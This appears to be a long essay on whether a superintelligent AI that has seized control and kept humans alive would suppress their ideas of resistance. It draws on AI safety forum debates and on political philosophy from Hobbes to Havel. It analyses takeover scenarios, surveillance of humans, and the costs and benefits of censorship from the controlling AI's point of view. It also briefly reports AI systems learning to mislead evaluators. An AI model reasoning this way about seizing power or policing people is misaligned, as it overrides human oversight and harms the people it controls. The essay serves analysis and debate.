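# Whether ideas of resistance would matter to a superintelligence with overwhelming power over humans

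## The situation to be judged and the two arguments

A superintelligence is an AI far better than any human or human group at nearly all intellectual and practical tasks. No such system exists yet. People who study the danger of building one have mostly asked whether it would escape human control and whether it would then kill everyone. Few have asked how it would treat the political ideas of the people it left alive, and most of that discussion is in forum exchanges about whether humans would remain a threat. Suppose a superintelligence took over and kept humans alive. It might let them keep their books of political philosophy and histories of revolt, since readers with no weapons, computers or allies could not act on them. It might instead remove the books because such books lead people to look for weapons, computers and allies.

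### How humans could lose control and survive

The scenario starts with a misaligned AI system, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) defines as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society at large. A system can become misaligned because developers reward something close to what they want instead of the thing itself. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers. A system can also draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

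Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Humanity could survive a permanent loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts this definition, allows for outcomes ranging from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, all lasting indefinitely. One outcome in this range is control by a *custodian AI*, a superintelligence that has taken control from humans, does not share their aims, and keeps them alive.

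In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in September 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, and gives reasons the AIs might keep people alive. Averaging over the ways a takeover could go, Greenblatt estimates that about half of the people then alive would die and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. (Extinction accounts for 25 percentage points of the first figure. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds roughly 25 more.) Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are best read as one informed person's guesses.

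An AI that expanded its industry at full speed would kill people as a side effect, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Sparing them would probably slow the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a very faint motive would probably be enough. The AI might care slightly about humans because of something in its training, or it might expect payment from others who care, such as aliens it meets later. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that some such motive exists, and sees around a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for example because the AI is in a hurry or is racing other AIs. Even if the AI spares people, they might survive only in a shelter, with the biosphere outside it gone.

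Nate Soares, who with Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), replied that the two sides agree on the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future and at best leave humans as something like zoo animals. But Soares doubted that an AI that cared faintly about people would preserve them as they are. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that preferences interact. Humans who love nature might still remove child-killing mosquitoes from it if they could, and an AI with a taste for preserving humans would probably want to make changes of its own. Soares thought the outcome involving alien buyers was too specific to deserve high odds, and he expected most versions of it to involve something most people would call death.

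Yudkowsky and Soares also claim more broadly that an AI that didn't care about humans would not keep them alive and free for some other purpose. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* they imagine an AI that values symmetry. Humans are symmetrical and make a lot of wheels, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. If only humans would do, it could clone the most symmetrical one and store the copies using few resources, much as egg producers have done with hens. Even farmers who are closer to their cattle decide which animals mate. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that happy, healthy, free people are "not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". Likewise, an AI that kept humans for some use would leave them the liberties that use required, which might not include having a library.

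An economist's model points the other way. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI with no rivals, ruling humans who cannot flee and whose welfare counts for nothing with it. The AI can seize everything at once and gain S, after which people have little reason to produce and it gets only s in each later period. Or it can tax, and gain a moderate T in every period. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the AI gives to the next period relative to the current one. Taxing for ever is then worth T/(1 − δ), while plunder is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI taxes when

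δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With invented values of 100 for S, 40 for T and 10 for s, taxing is the better choice once δ reaches two-thirds. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to choose taxing, and so to rule as a "rational autocrat" or, in a harsher version, as a rational slave-owner.

The model works only if humans keep making something the AI would rather not make itself. Thompson defends this assumption by comparative advantage, arguing that the AI has better uses for its processing power than mundane work and so leaves that work to people. Soares had already answered this kind of argument in a forum post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he argued that once an AI can rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, it has no reason to keep the worse one. That seems right for an AI at the limits of technology, so Thompson's argument holds, at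 most, for the period before an AI reaches those limits.

John Clark Levin, answering Greenblatt in 2026, expects an AI takeover to kill nearly everyone, about 89% of people on average. He argues that humans would fight if they saw that the oceans were about to boil, and that the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. He sees few stable outcomes in which billions die and the rest are so little trouble that the AI lets them live. On that view, any survivors would have very little left to fight with.

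These writers disagree widely about how likely a custodian AI is, though none of them rules out every form of human survival. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill everyone "but only mostly", with stored records and occasional emulations of humans as the exceptions. How humans survive matters more here than how likely they are to survive, because the question about ideas arises only for humans who still read, talk and remember. An AI would not need to censor people it had edited into contentment or stored as data.

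### Before and after control is secure

A controller has an *overwhelming power advantage* when no open contest with humans could put its rule in doubt. A controller still securing its rule is in a different position, since humans may still hold armies, power stations and data centres. The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a stage like this, in which AIs without an overwhelming advantage could come into conflict with humans who command AIs of their own. Greenblatt reasons in the Redwood Research notes that an AI without total dominance has more reason to kill, because even a slight threat from humans lowers its odds of keeping power.

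An AI that could still lose power would also have reason to ban pamphlets. *Preventive repression*, which is action against people or ideas before any challenge has occurred, makes sense for a ruler who could still lose. The rulers of ordinary dictatorships can and do fall, so evidence about them applies poorly to a controller that no uprising could threaten.

It is harder to say what happens once control is secure. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argued that killing humans would be easier than building monitoring that could catch every attempt they made to build a competing superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the post that this is plausible mainly for weak AI. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity well below one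 in a billion. Some of those resources might go to *monitoring of acts*, which means watching and stopping what people do without interfering with what they read, say or think. Soares and Christiano were arguing about whether humans would live, and neither mentioned books. Their disagreement is still relevant to books, because a controller that can make people harmless with very few resources has less reason to fear what they read.

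### Four kinds of material

*Means* are whatever would let people harm or escape a controller, such as weapons, computers, organisation, technical knowledge and allies. *Ideas of resistance* are writings and memories that justify, describe or celebrate opposing a ruler, as distinct from technical instructions. The material in real libraries does not fit neatly into these two categories, and a controller might well treat each of four kinds of material differently.

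Technical instructions come closest to being means themselves. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), written by a group mostly at Google, introduced the transformer, the design on which most large language models are based. The paper contains no politics, but a custodian that feared a *rival AI*, a second powerful AI that humans might build or win over and that could oppose it, would probably remove the paper long before any manifesto. The custodian could do so and still leave every idea of resistance in circulation.

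Accounts of how people organised a revolt are harder to classify. C. L. R. James's *The Black Jacobins* (1938) tells how the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue overthrew their masters and founded Haiti. James celebrates the revolution, and he also describes how its leaders secretly planned the rising across many plantations, using religious gatherings as cover. Organisation is a means, so a controller could object to the description of the planning without objecting to the praise.

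Philosophy provides a clearer test. John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) argues that a people may resist and replace a ruler who betrays the trust they placed in government. It gives reasons for revolt but no method, so if a custodian AI suppressed it, the reason would be what the argument might lead readers to do.

The last kind is the memory of having been free. Stefan Zweig's memoir *The World of Yesterday* (1942) recalls travelling to India and America before 1914 without a passport. Zweig does not urge anyone to rebel, and the passage barely counts as an idea of resistance. But a reader who needs a permit to leave town learns from it that people once managed without permits. Such memories do not need a book, since people who lived through the earlier time can tell their children.

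### The arguments in premises

The *tolerance argument* is the claim that a controller can ignore ideas of resistance once people lack the means to act on them. Spelled out, it runs:

1. A controller has reason to suppress an idea only if the idea could lead to acts that harm the controller or let people escape it.
2. Ideas lead to such acts only where people have means.
3. Under an overwhelming power advantage, people have no means now.
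4. People who have no means now will have none later, whatever they read.
5. So the controller has no reason to suppress ideas of resistance.

The *suppression argument* is the claim that even a vastly superior controller would suppress such ideas, because they lead people to seek means:

1. A controller has reason to suppress an idea if the idea could lead to acts that harm the controller or let people escape it.
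2. Ideas of resistance lead some people to look for means they do not have.
3. People who have no means now may find some later.
4. The harm they could then do outweighs the cost of suppression.
5. So the controller suppresses ideas of resistance.

The two arguments differ on whether humans who have no means of resisting now will also have none later. Both sides can accept that people are helpless today, and that Locke makes readers restless and leads a few of them to search for a way out. Those who expect the AI to tolerate such ideas think the search cannot succeed and so threatens nobody. Those who expect suppression point out that a custodian AI might rule for thousands of years, and over that time a single successful search could be enough to end its rule.

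An overwhelming power advantage means that the superintelligence would win an open contest, but people looking for ways to resist would probably do so in secret. The advantage therefore does not settle whether their ideas would matter. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the kind of superiority that would let one agent dominate the world, says that domination may require a position unassailable "by existing or future attacks". A controller could be safe from every existing attack and still be unsure about future ones. If "overwhelming" is defined to include safety from future attacks, the tolerance argument becomes correct by definition, and the dispute becomes whether any controller could know that it was in such a position.

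The premises also suggest an order in which to test them. The first question is whether the controller depends on human obedience, because subjects can resist a ruler that needs their work by withholding it. If it does not, the next question is which other means of resistance humans could still obtain, and how. The third is whether ideas lead people to look for such means or only give words to people who were already looking. The next step is to check what human rulers with overwhelming power have done about ideas. A custodian AI might also have a better option than a ban, most obviously monitoring acts. The final step is to weigh any remaining risk against the drawbacks of suppression, including the loss of unaltered human culture if the AI values it.

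## Whether the controller depends on human obedience

Rulers have feared books for centuries, and philosophers who asked whether that fear made sense kept returning to the fact that rulers need other people to carry out their orders. A king cannot collect taxes or put down a riot alone. If a custodian AI also needed people, their opinion of its rule could bring it down, as it has brought down kings. If it needed nobody, most of the classic reasons for fearing books would not apply, and anyone who still expected the AI to suppress books would need a different reason.

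### Hobbes, Spinoza and Kant on dangerous reading

Thomas Hobbes lived through the English Civil War and blamed it partly on the classics. In *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Common-wealth*, chapter 29 of *Leviathan* (1651), he names the reading of Greek and Roman histories as one of the most frequent causes of rebellion against monarchs. He says young men enjoy reading about the victories of ancient armies and conclude that popular government made the ancients great, overlooking how often those governments fell into civil war. The same writers tell them that killing a king is lawful as long as they call him a tyrant first, and their readers come to think of every subject of a monarch as a slave.

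The books change only the reader's opinion of what a subject may do, without supplying a weapon or a plan, but Hobbes thought that was enough to make them dangerous. He compared their effect to the bite of a mad dog, and could imagine nothing more harmful to a monarchy than letting people read them publicly without "correctives of discreet Masters" to draw the venom. Strictly, this calls for supervised reading rather than a ban, although a ruler with too few suitable teachers might ban the books instead.

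He repeated the charge in his history of the war, *Behemoth*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* dates to 1679. He wrote that gentlemen who had read the ancients in their youth carried their admiration for republics into Parliament, and he likened the universities to the Trojan horse. But the gentlemen could not have made a war without ordinary people to follow them, and Hobbes concluded that the power of the mighty has no foundation except the opinion and belief of the people.

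Spinoza agreed that opinions matter to rulers, but he wrote on the title page of his *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670) that a state can allow freedom to philosophise without danger and cannot refuse it without destroying its own peace. The book broke the Dutch censorship laws, so his publisher printed a false place of publication.

In chapter 20, Spinoza gives an early defence of monitoring people's acts and leaving their ideas alone. He argues that rulers can make people stay silent, at least for a while, but cannot make them believe. When people form a state, they give up the right to act on their own judgement, because nobody could live in peace otherwise, but they keep the judgement itself. A sensible ruler therefore governs what people do and lets them think what they like and say what they think.

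Spinoza also thought that policing opinion makes a ruler less safe. Laws against opinions have little effect on flatterers and misers, who will say whatever benefits them. They mostly harm upright people, who resent having their beliefs treated as crimes, and some of whom then conspire against the government. Executing such people makes them martyrs. Everyone else learns to think one thing and say another, which destroys the good faith that government depends on. Spinoza's example of successful tolerance was Amsterdam, where people of every sect traded with each other and asked only whether a man was rich and honest. He contrasted it with the quarrel between two Dutch religious parties, the Remonstrants and the Counter-Remonstrants, which became a schism once politicians tried to settle it by law.

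Ideas of resistance, however, mostly fall under an exception that Spinoza made. He would let citizens argue that a law is bad, as long as they put their case to the authorities and obey in the meantime. But he considered people seditious if they held that the supreme power has no rights over them, because of the actions that such a view involves. He would probably have said the same of a reader persuaded by Locke that the people may replace their ruler. So Spinoza's chapter supports leaving the whole library alone less strongly than its reputation suggests.

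Spinoza's argument is also hard to apply to a custodian because each harm he expected from censorship reaches the ruler through people, who conspire, follow a martyr, or stop dealing honestly with the government. An AI that did not need anyone's good faith would not be harmed by losing it. In chapter 17, Spinoza himself acknowledged that if people could lose their natural rights so completely that they could never again oppose the sovereign, the sovereign could practise the most violent tyranny with impunity. He thought such a complete loss impossible, and in a note he recalled a case from Tacitus in which two common soldiers set out to change who ruled Rome and succeeded.

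A century later, Immanuel Kant described a ruler who could safely let people talk. *An Answer to the Question: "What is Enlightenment?"* (1784) praised Frederick II of Prussia as the one ruler in the world who said, "Argue as much as you like and about whatever you like, but obey!" Kant reconciled argument with obedience by separating what people must do in their posts from what they may publish as writers. An officer on duty must carry out an order without quibbling, but may afterwards publish an essay on the military's mistakes. Likewise, a citizen must pay a tax but may call it unjust in print.

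Kant added that a ruler could say this only if he was enlightened himself, had "no fear of phantoms", and had a large, well-disciplined army to keep order. A republic, Kant thought, would not dare. He found it paradoxical that a people with somewhat less civil freedom could end up with more freedom to think. Of the older texts, this one comes closest to the tolerance argument that a ruler made secure by force has no reason to mind what people write. A superintelligence with overwhelming power would seem to be more secure than Frederick was.

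Yet Kant predicted in his last paragraph that people who think freely gradually become more able to act freely, and that their thinking eventually influences the government, which finds that it profits by treating them with dignity. Kant hoped for this, but a suspicious ruler could read the same paragraph as a reason to start censoring. A government profits from treating its subjects with dignity mainly because it relies on their work and loyalty, so even this slow effect may depend on the ruler needing them.

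### Why the army obeys

Unlike Hobbes before him, Kant took the army's discipline for granted. In *Behemoth*, one of Hobbes's two speakers says that nothing can force people to obey the laws if they do not know their duty. He imagines the reply that an army could, and asks, "But what shall force the army?" He mentions the janissaries, the Ottoman sultan's household troops, who had killed Sultan Osman II in 1622.

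The fullest answers to Hobbes's question come from Étienne de La Boétie, who wrote about a century before him, and David Hume, who published his answer in 1741. Both also answer Kant, although neither lived to read him.

La Boétie, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, denied that guards protect a tyrant. He claimed that Roman emperors' own archers killed more of them than their guards saved. He thought a tyrant stays in power through a chain of people who gain from his rule. Five or six men influence him directly, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand hold offices under the six hundred, until millions are tied to the tyrant. The numbers are illustrative, but the structure is familiar from most dictatorships since. Each person in the chain obeys because he benefits, and makes the people below him obey too.

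*Anti-Dictator*, an English translation of the same essay, argues that subjects can free themselves from a tyrant without fighting him. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, like anyone else, so he needs his subjects to spy on and beat one another. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie wrote, and the tyrant will fall like a great statue whose pedestal has been pulled away.

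La Boétie exempted subjects held down by an outside force from his call to stop serving. When a nation loses a war and has to serve the winner, as Athens served the Thirty Tyrants, he thought its obedience was neither surprising nor shameful, because it could only bear the evil and hope for better. People under a custodian AI would be much more like the defeated Athenians than like the Frenchmen he was scolding.

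Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, gives the argument in a form that is easier to test. It runs roughly like this:

1. The governed are many and the governors few, so superior force is always on the side of the governed.
2. A ruler's own bodily force "can reach but a small way", so he can frighten people only if others will act on his orders.
3. Those others obey because they think the government useful, because they think it has a right to rule, or because they presume that everybody else thinks so.
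4. Therefore every government, including the most despotic and military, rests on opinion.

Hume accepts that fear, reward and affection help keep people in line, but he says they are secondary. Nobody would have reason to fear a tyrant whose only authority was fear, because no one would carry out his threats.

Hume also specifies whose opinion matters. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome, he writes, might drive his harmless subjects like brute beasts, against their inclination, but he had to lead his mamluks or praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". So even among human rulers, the views of the general public may count for little while the enforcers stay loyal, and a shrewd despot would worry far more about what his officers read than about what the peasants read. La Boétie, drawing on Xenophon, describes rulers who hire foreign soldiers because they dare not arm the people they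 have wronged. Such rulers still depend on the opinion of the soldiers they hire.

### How human rulers fall

Katharine Chorley's *Armies and the Art of Revolution* (1943), a study of modern uprisings, concludes that rebels cannot beat a government that has full control of a professional army and is free to use it. Revolutions succeed when the army splits, stands aside or changes sides. The classic case is Petrograd in 1917, where soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on crowds on 26 February, by the Russian calendar, and mutinied the next morning. By that evening tens of thousands of soldiers from other regiments had joined them. The tsar abdicated three days later.

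The American political scientist Gene Sharp extended the point from soldiers to everybody. In *From Dictatorship to Democracy* (1993), a handbook that activists in many countries have used, he retells a fourteenth-century Chinese fable. An old man keeps monkeys, sends them up the mountain each day to gather fruit, takes a tenth of it, and flogs any monkey that fails to hand over its share. One day a small monkey asks whether the old man planted the fruit trees, and whether the monkeys could take the fruit without his permission. The others realise that he didn't and that they could. That night they break out and take the stored fruit with them, and the old man starves. Sharp argues that rulers get their money, skills, information and enforcement from people who can stop supplying them, so organised refusal can topple a dictatorship without weapons.

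In the fable, the revolt begins with an idea. The monkeys already had the means to revolt, and the small monkey only asked them a few questions. Hobbes is right about cases like this, and a ruler who wanted to be safe would have silenced the small monkey.

In his essay *The Power of the Powerless* (1978), Václav Havel, the Czech playwright who later became president, describes a greengrocer who puts a sign saying "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. Neither the greengrocer nor his customers care about the slogan. He puts it up because everyone does, and because if he stopped, he would lose his post and some of his pay, and his children might lose their chance of higher education. Havel thought the state had to react this harshly to such a trivial act because the system depended on everyone going along with it, and one man who openly refused would show others that they could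 refuse too.

The economist Timur Kuran explained why regimes of this kind look solid until they collapse. He calls what the greengrocer does preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private one. If most people do it, nobody, including the government and the people who want change, can tell how many others want it. La Boétie had noticed much the same thing about the Ottoman Empire. He believed that the sultan kept education scarce, and he observed that lovers of liberty there, however numerous, achieved nothing because they did not know one another. In "Now Out of Never" (1991), on the revolutions in eastern Europe, Kuran cites a survey taken in East Germany a few months after the Berlin Wall opened. About three-quarters of the respondents said that the events had taken them completely by surprise.

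"Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, shows how a crowd can go from quiet to revolt with little warning. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must have joined a riot before that person will. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each, the person with threshold 0 starts alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

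Without the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter starts as before, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. (Granovetter raised that person's threshold to 2 instead, with the same result.) More generally, removing the person with threshold *k* stops the riot at *k* people. Removing an early joiner therefore shrinks the riot far more than removing a late one, and two crowds that are almost equally angry can behave very differently.

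The model also shows the effect a book might have. Suppose the person with threshold 1 is gone, and the others have all read something that makes them slightly bolder, so that every threshold above zero drops by one. The remaining thresholds are now 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 98, and all 99 people join. The book reverses the effect of the arrest without turning anybody into a revolutionary. For a human ruler who cannot see the thresholds, this is about the best reason to fear ideas of resistance.

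Soldiers and officials also have thresholds for disobeying, and theirs decide the outcome. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best formations, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors removed him and later court-martialled him. Other officers led the troops in, and the troops opened fire. Xu's refusal did not lead many others to refuse, and the government survived a protest movement far larger than many that have succeeded.

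### When machines replace soldiers and officials

All of this assumes that orders pass through people. Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, a short book on governing with AI, calls the people who carry out orders "implicit guardrails". Employees sometimes refuse to break the law, and when they comply, one of them may tell the public. Soldiers may refuse to fire on civilians. More basically, an institution fails if the people who work in it walk out. Fisher argues that automating the institution removes these restraints and leaves power with whoever is at the top.

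Fisher probably overstates how reliably soldiers' refusal to obey has restrained rulers. He writes that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, but the soldiers in Beijing did fire, as did the Volynsky regiment the day before its mutiny. Human enforcers have often done terrible things on command. Still, the possibility of refusal can deter a ruler who can't predict whether soldiers will obey, and an army of reliably obedient machines would remove that uncertainty.

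Other writers have reached the same view from different starting points. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a head of state, a general or a company executive could use AI to seize power. Today, anyone who wants to take over a country has to win over many people, or at least keep them from interfering. A tiny group could manage without those people if it had AI systems that were loyal to one person and able to do the work of soldiers and staff. Anthropic makes a related point in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. People who seized power illegitimately have needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to cooperate. Those people sometimes refused, and Anthropic wants Claude to refuse too.

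In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power without a coup. They argue that governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, governments need their citizens less, and citizens lose the influence that came from being needed, even if no one plans to take it from them. Voting may continue for a while, but strikes have little effect if no one relies on the strikers' work.

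These writers are mostly reasoning about human institutions that still exist, and no fully automated army has yet faced an uprising. Their argument is still fairly direct, and it can be checked against Hume's steps. His first premise is that the governed have superior force, but machines that fight better than people give the ruler that advantage. His second is that a ruler's own force doesn't reach far, which is true of one person but not of a system that directs millions of robots, cameras and drones. Without those two premises, the third no longer applies, because the ruler doesn't need human enforcers whose opinion could turn. If the old man in Sharp's fable had a fruit-picking machine, he would not starve when the monkeys left.

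The threshold model leads to the same conclusion. Even if every threshold in the crowd fell to zero and all 100 people took to the street, the protest would not affect anything the ruler depends on. The crowd in Petrograd won because the soldiers facing it were people who might join. A crowd facing machines could win only through its own actions, so the outcome would depend on whether its members had the means to win by themselves.

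So the inference holds for its main case. Once machines handle enforcement and production, the reply to Kant drawn from La Boétie and Hume fails, and Kant's confident ruler becomes possible in a form Kant could not have imagined. The state Havel described had to punish a greengrocer for refusing to display a sign because it depended on appearances. A controller that gained nothing from the sign would have no reason to require it.

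However, the inference rules out only one way that books could lead to the ruler's fall, which is by turning people the ruler needs against it. It does not show that people could never find another. It also assumes that the machines themselves cannot be won over. A custodian that worked through many AI agents might have to rely on something like opinion to lead them, so winning them over belongs among the other means humans might obtain.

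### A custodian that still uses human labour

Hume's reply applies to the extent that the custodian needs people, and it matters what it needs them for. If it used human guards, informers or administrators, it would be somewhat like the sultan who relied on his mamluks, and would have reason to care what those people read. Even then, it would depend on them only if its machines could not cope with a mutiny, for example by having drones quickly replace the guards.

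If people only produce things, refusing to work gives them some leverage without giving them a way to remove the ruler. Thompson's tax-or-plunder model can show how much. Keep the same invented numbers (40 a period from taxing, or 100 at once and 10 a period afterwards) and let the AI value each period at 0.9 of the one before. Taxing for ever is then worth

40 / (1 − 0.9) = 400.

If everyone refused to work for it, permanently, the AI could still fall back on plunder, which is worth

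100 + (0.9 × 10) / (1 − 0.9) = 190.

The AI loses 210 in the strike, more than half of what its rule was worth, but stays in charge. It would therefore have some reason to suppress a book that made such a strike more likely. If the book raised the chance by one in a thousand, suppressing it would be worth up to 0.21 to the AI. That is small, but the AI might lose less than that by removing the book.

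The figure falls as soon as the AI can replace the workers. Suppose it could build machines that did the same work for a single payment of 50. A strike could then cost it at most 50, and it should pay at most 0.05 to suppress the book. A superintelligence would presumably keep getting better at building such machines, so human workers' leverage would shrink year by year. It would therefore have most reason to censor early on, when people still ran its power stations and chip factories, and rules it made then might outlast the need for them.

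In the meantime, the controller could police people more closely the more it needed them. Only a minority of workers would be hard to replace. The controller would have more reason to worry about Locke's ideas reaching an engineer who kept a reactor running than reaching a farmer whose crop it could do without.

George Orwell imagined a state that does almost exactly this. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) the Party rules Oceania, and about 85% of the population are proles, labourers whom it hardly bothers to indoctrinate. Most of them have no telescreen, the device that watches Party members at home. According to the forbidden book that Winston Smith, a minor official, reads in secret, the masses can have intellectual liberty because they have no intellect, and their opinions are a matter of indifference. A Party member, by contrast, may not hold a wrong opinion on even the most unimportant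 subject. The difference fits Hume's account of the sultan. Party members run the ministries, keep the records and work for the police, so the regime would be in danger if they changed their minds, whereas it can let the proles complain.

A novel cannot show that such a state would last, and Orwell gave the proles more potential power than people would have under a custodian. They do Oceania's manual work and vastly outnumber everyone else, and Winston thinks they could destroy the Party if they became aware of their strength. According to the book he reads, they would also become dangerous if industry advanced enough that the Party had to educate them. The Party does not rely entirely on their ignorance. A few Thought Police agents move among the proles and eliminate the handful who might become dangerous.

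The proles are free to think, but they have nothing true to read about the past, because the Party rewrites every newspaper and history to control its own members. Winston buys a drink in a pub for a man old enough to remember life before the Revolution and asks him whether people were freer then. The old man talks about top hats and complains that beer no longer comes in pints, but he doesn't answer the question.

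## Which means of resistance humans could still obtain

If a custodian AI does not need people's work, they cannot bring it down by refusing to work. They would have to harm it or escape from it, and the tolerance argument assumes that people who cannot do either now will never find a way. Two exchanges on AI safety forums come closest to testing that assumption.

### The 2022 exchange

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that training one powerful model on a wide range of tasks with human feedback would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific precautions. A reader asked why such an AI would bother to take over, any more than God would take over from the ants. Cotra answered that "takeover" meant the steps an AI would take while humans could still fight back, for example by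 destroying its data centres. An AI that was already secure might well leave Earth alone, since it would lose very little by doing so.

A commenter objected that humans might build a second AI, which could break out and endanger the first, so the first AI would want to cripple humanity's computing. Cotra replied that it could do this without killing anyone, and that making humans and their future AIs harmless seemed about as easy as vaporising the Earth. The commenter thought it would be harder, because a world government that stopped people from building computers, or an AI watching over the planet, seemed complicated, especially if people were to keep enough freedom to build small societies of their own. Killing everyone, the commenter thought, might take less than a day.

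Cotra then suggested that the ruling AI might not need to stop people from building computers. If it had far more computing power than anyone could assemble on Earth, it could easily defeat any AIs humans trained, and it would not have to watch them especially closely.

The commenter agreed that an army of a hundred would barely bother an army of a billion, but was less sure that an AI could dismiss a smaller AI so easily, even with a trillion times its computing power. The commenter later added that the smaller AI would probably not threaten the larger one's existence, but that the argument only required living with the threat to be notably worse for the larger AI than killing the humans.

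The comparison with armies is open to doubt. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that disabled thousands of machines on the early internet, by one rough estimate a tenth of the total, although he commanded almost none of its computing power. His program exploited ordinary programming errors and weak passwords, which a superintelligence would presumably have removed from its own systems long before humans, or a small AI working for them, could find any.

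Another commenter proposed guarding the people instead of crippling their computers. Ruling AIs could easily give each human many small, superintelligent drone police, which would watch constantly, restrain any physical action, and put controls into every computer and robot. People could live in great wealth but could not do anything that might hurt the AIs, such as setting off vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. The guards would use a tiny portion of the solar system's resources.

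The commenter who had worried about a second AI welcomed a concrete proposal, but thought it might not contain people for 10^36 years, which the commenter recalled as an estimate of how long life could last in this universe. In that time "some Ramanujan-like figure" might work out the basics of an AI in his head, share them, and find a hidden place to run it, perhaps on a physical medium that the drones were not tracking. People might also produce extraordinarily intelligent children. Even if humans lasted only as long as the Sun, they would have about five billion years to try.

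The proposal has the gap this reply describes, because the drones restrain physical actions and thinking about mathematics is hardly a physical action. But running an AI would take physical action, since someone would have to build or borrow a machine while several superintelligent guards watched.

### The 2023 exchange

The following year, Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI would have reason to worry about humans, because a humanity that had just built one superintelligence could build another if nobody stopped it. People alone might stand no chance against the first superintelligence, but the second could in principle be a problem for it. Soares thought that killing everyone would be easier than monitoring them or making all the AI's infrastructure proof against a superintelligence of unknown design.

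Christiano gave little explanation for the figures in his reply, which were under a trillionth of resources for less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble. He noted that a trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year. But he gave no calculation for the one-in-a-billion figure and did not say whether it covered a single year or the AI's whole reign, which matters a good deal if the reign is long.

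Soares suspected that they disagreed about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. He expected any fight over resources to be short. That fits poorly with his footnote, because if the first AI pulls ahead so quickly, a rival that starts years later on whatever hardware humans have left should have almost no chance. His argument can still work if guarding people takes more resources than killing them, but then it depends heavily on how many resources guarding takes.

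Another commenter in the same thread claimed that several superintelligent police per human would use little energy compared with what the humans themselves burn. The police could also run the human habitat, and they would be copies of machines the AI society already used everywhere else.

A rough calculation shows when this is true. A human body uses about 100 watts. If each of eight billion people had ten guards that used 100 watts apiece, the guards would need

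8 × 10^9 × 10 × 100 = 8 × 10^12 watts.

The guards would use 8 × 10^12 watts. That is about 0.02 trillionths of the Sun's output of about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, well within Christiano's limit, but it is also about two-fifths of humanity's current energy use. If each guard needed 10 kilowatts, about as much as a server with eight current AI chips, the total would be a hundred times higher, at about 2 trillionths of the Sun's output and about forty times humanity's current energy use.

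So the guards would use only a tiny fraction of the energy available to a custodian that collects a large share of the Sun's output, but far too much for one that still runs on Earth's power stations. Until it can collect enough solar energy, the custodian could guard fewer people, or guard chip factories instead.

### Knowledge in place of hardware

A custodian that confiscated every large computer might seem safe from a rival AI. How safe it was would depend on how much computing an AI needs, and researchers have been reducing that amount quickly by finding more efficient methods. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms were improving about sixfold a year. If a model of some fixed ability takes *C* operations to train today, then after *t* years at that rate it takes

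*C* / 6^*t*.

If the computing needed fell sixfold each year, training a system to the same ability would take about 7,800 times less computing after five years (6^5 = 7,776). People who knew the newer methods could then use one chip for a year to do a training run that once took 7,800 chips for a year.

The formula also gives the time it would take for better methods to make up for lost hardware. If people kept a fraction *f* of the computing they needed at the start, they would have enough after

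log(1/*f*) / log 6 years.

For a millionth, that is 7.7 years, and for a trillionth, the ratio from the 2022 exchange, it is 15.4 years. Humans would then have an AI as good as the one they lacked the resources for at first, but they would still be behind the custodian, which would also have improved.

The rate depends on thousands of people testing ideas on enormous numbers of chips, with more and more help from AI. Without the chips, nobody could find out which ideas work. Some improvements help only in very large training runs. Small models also get better partly by learning from the output of large ones, which people under a custodian would not have. If research ended on the day of the takeover, *t* would stop growing and people would keep only the savings already made.

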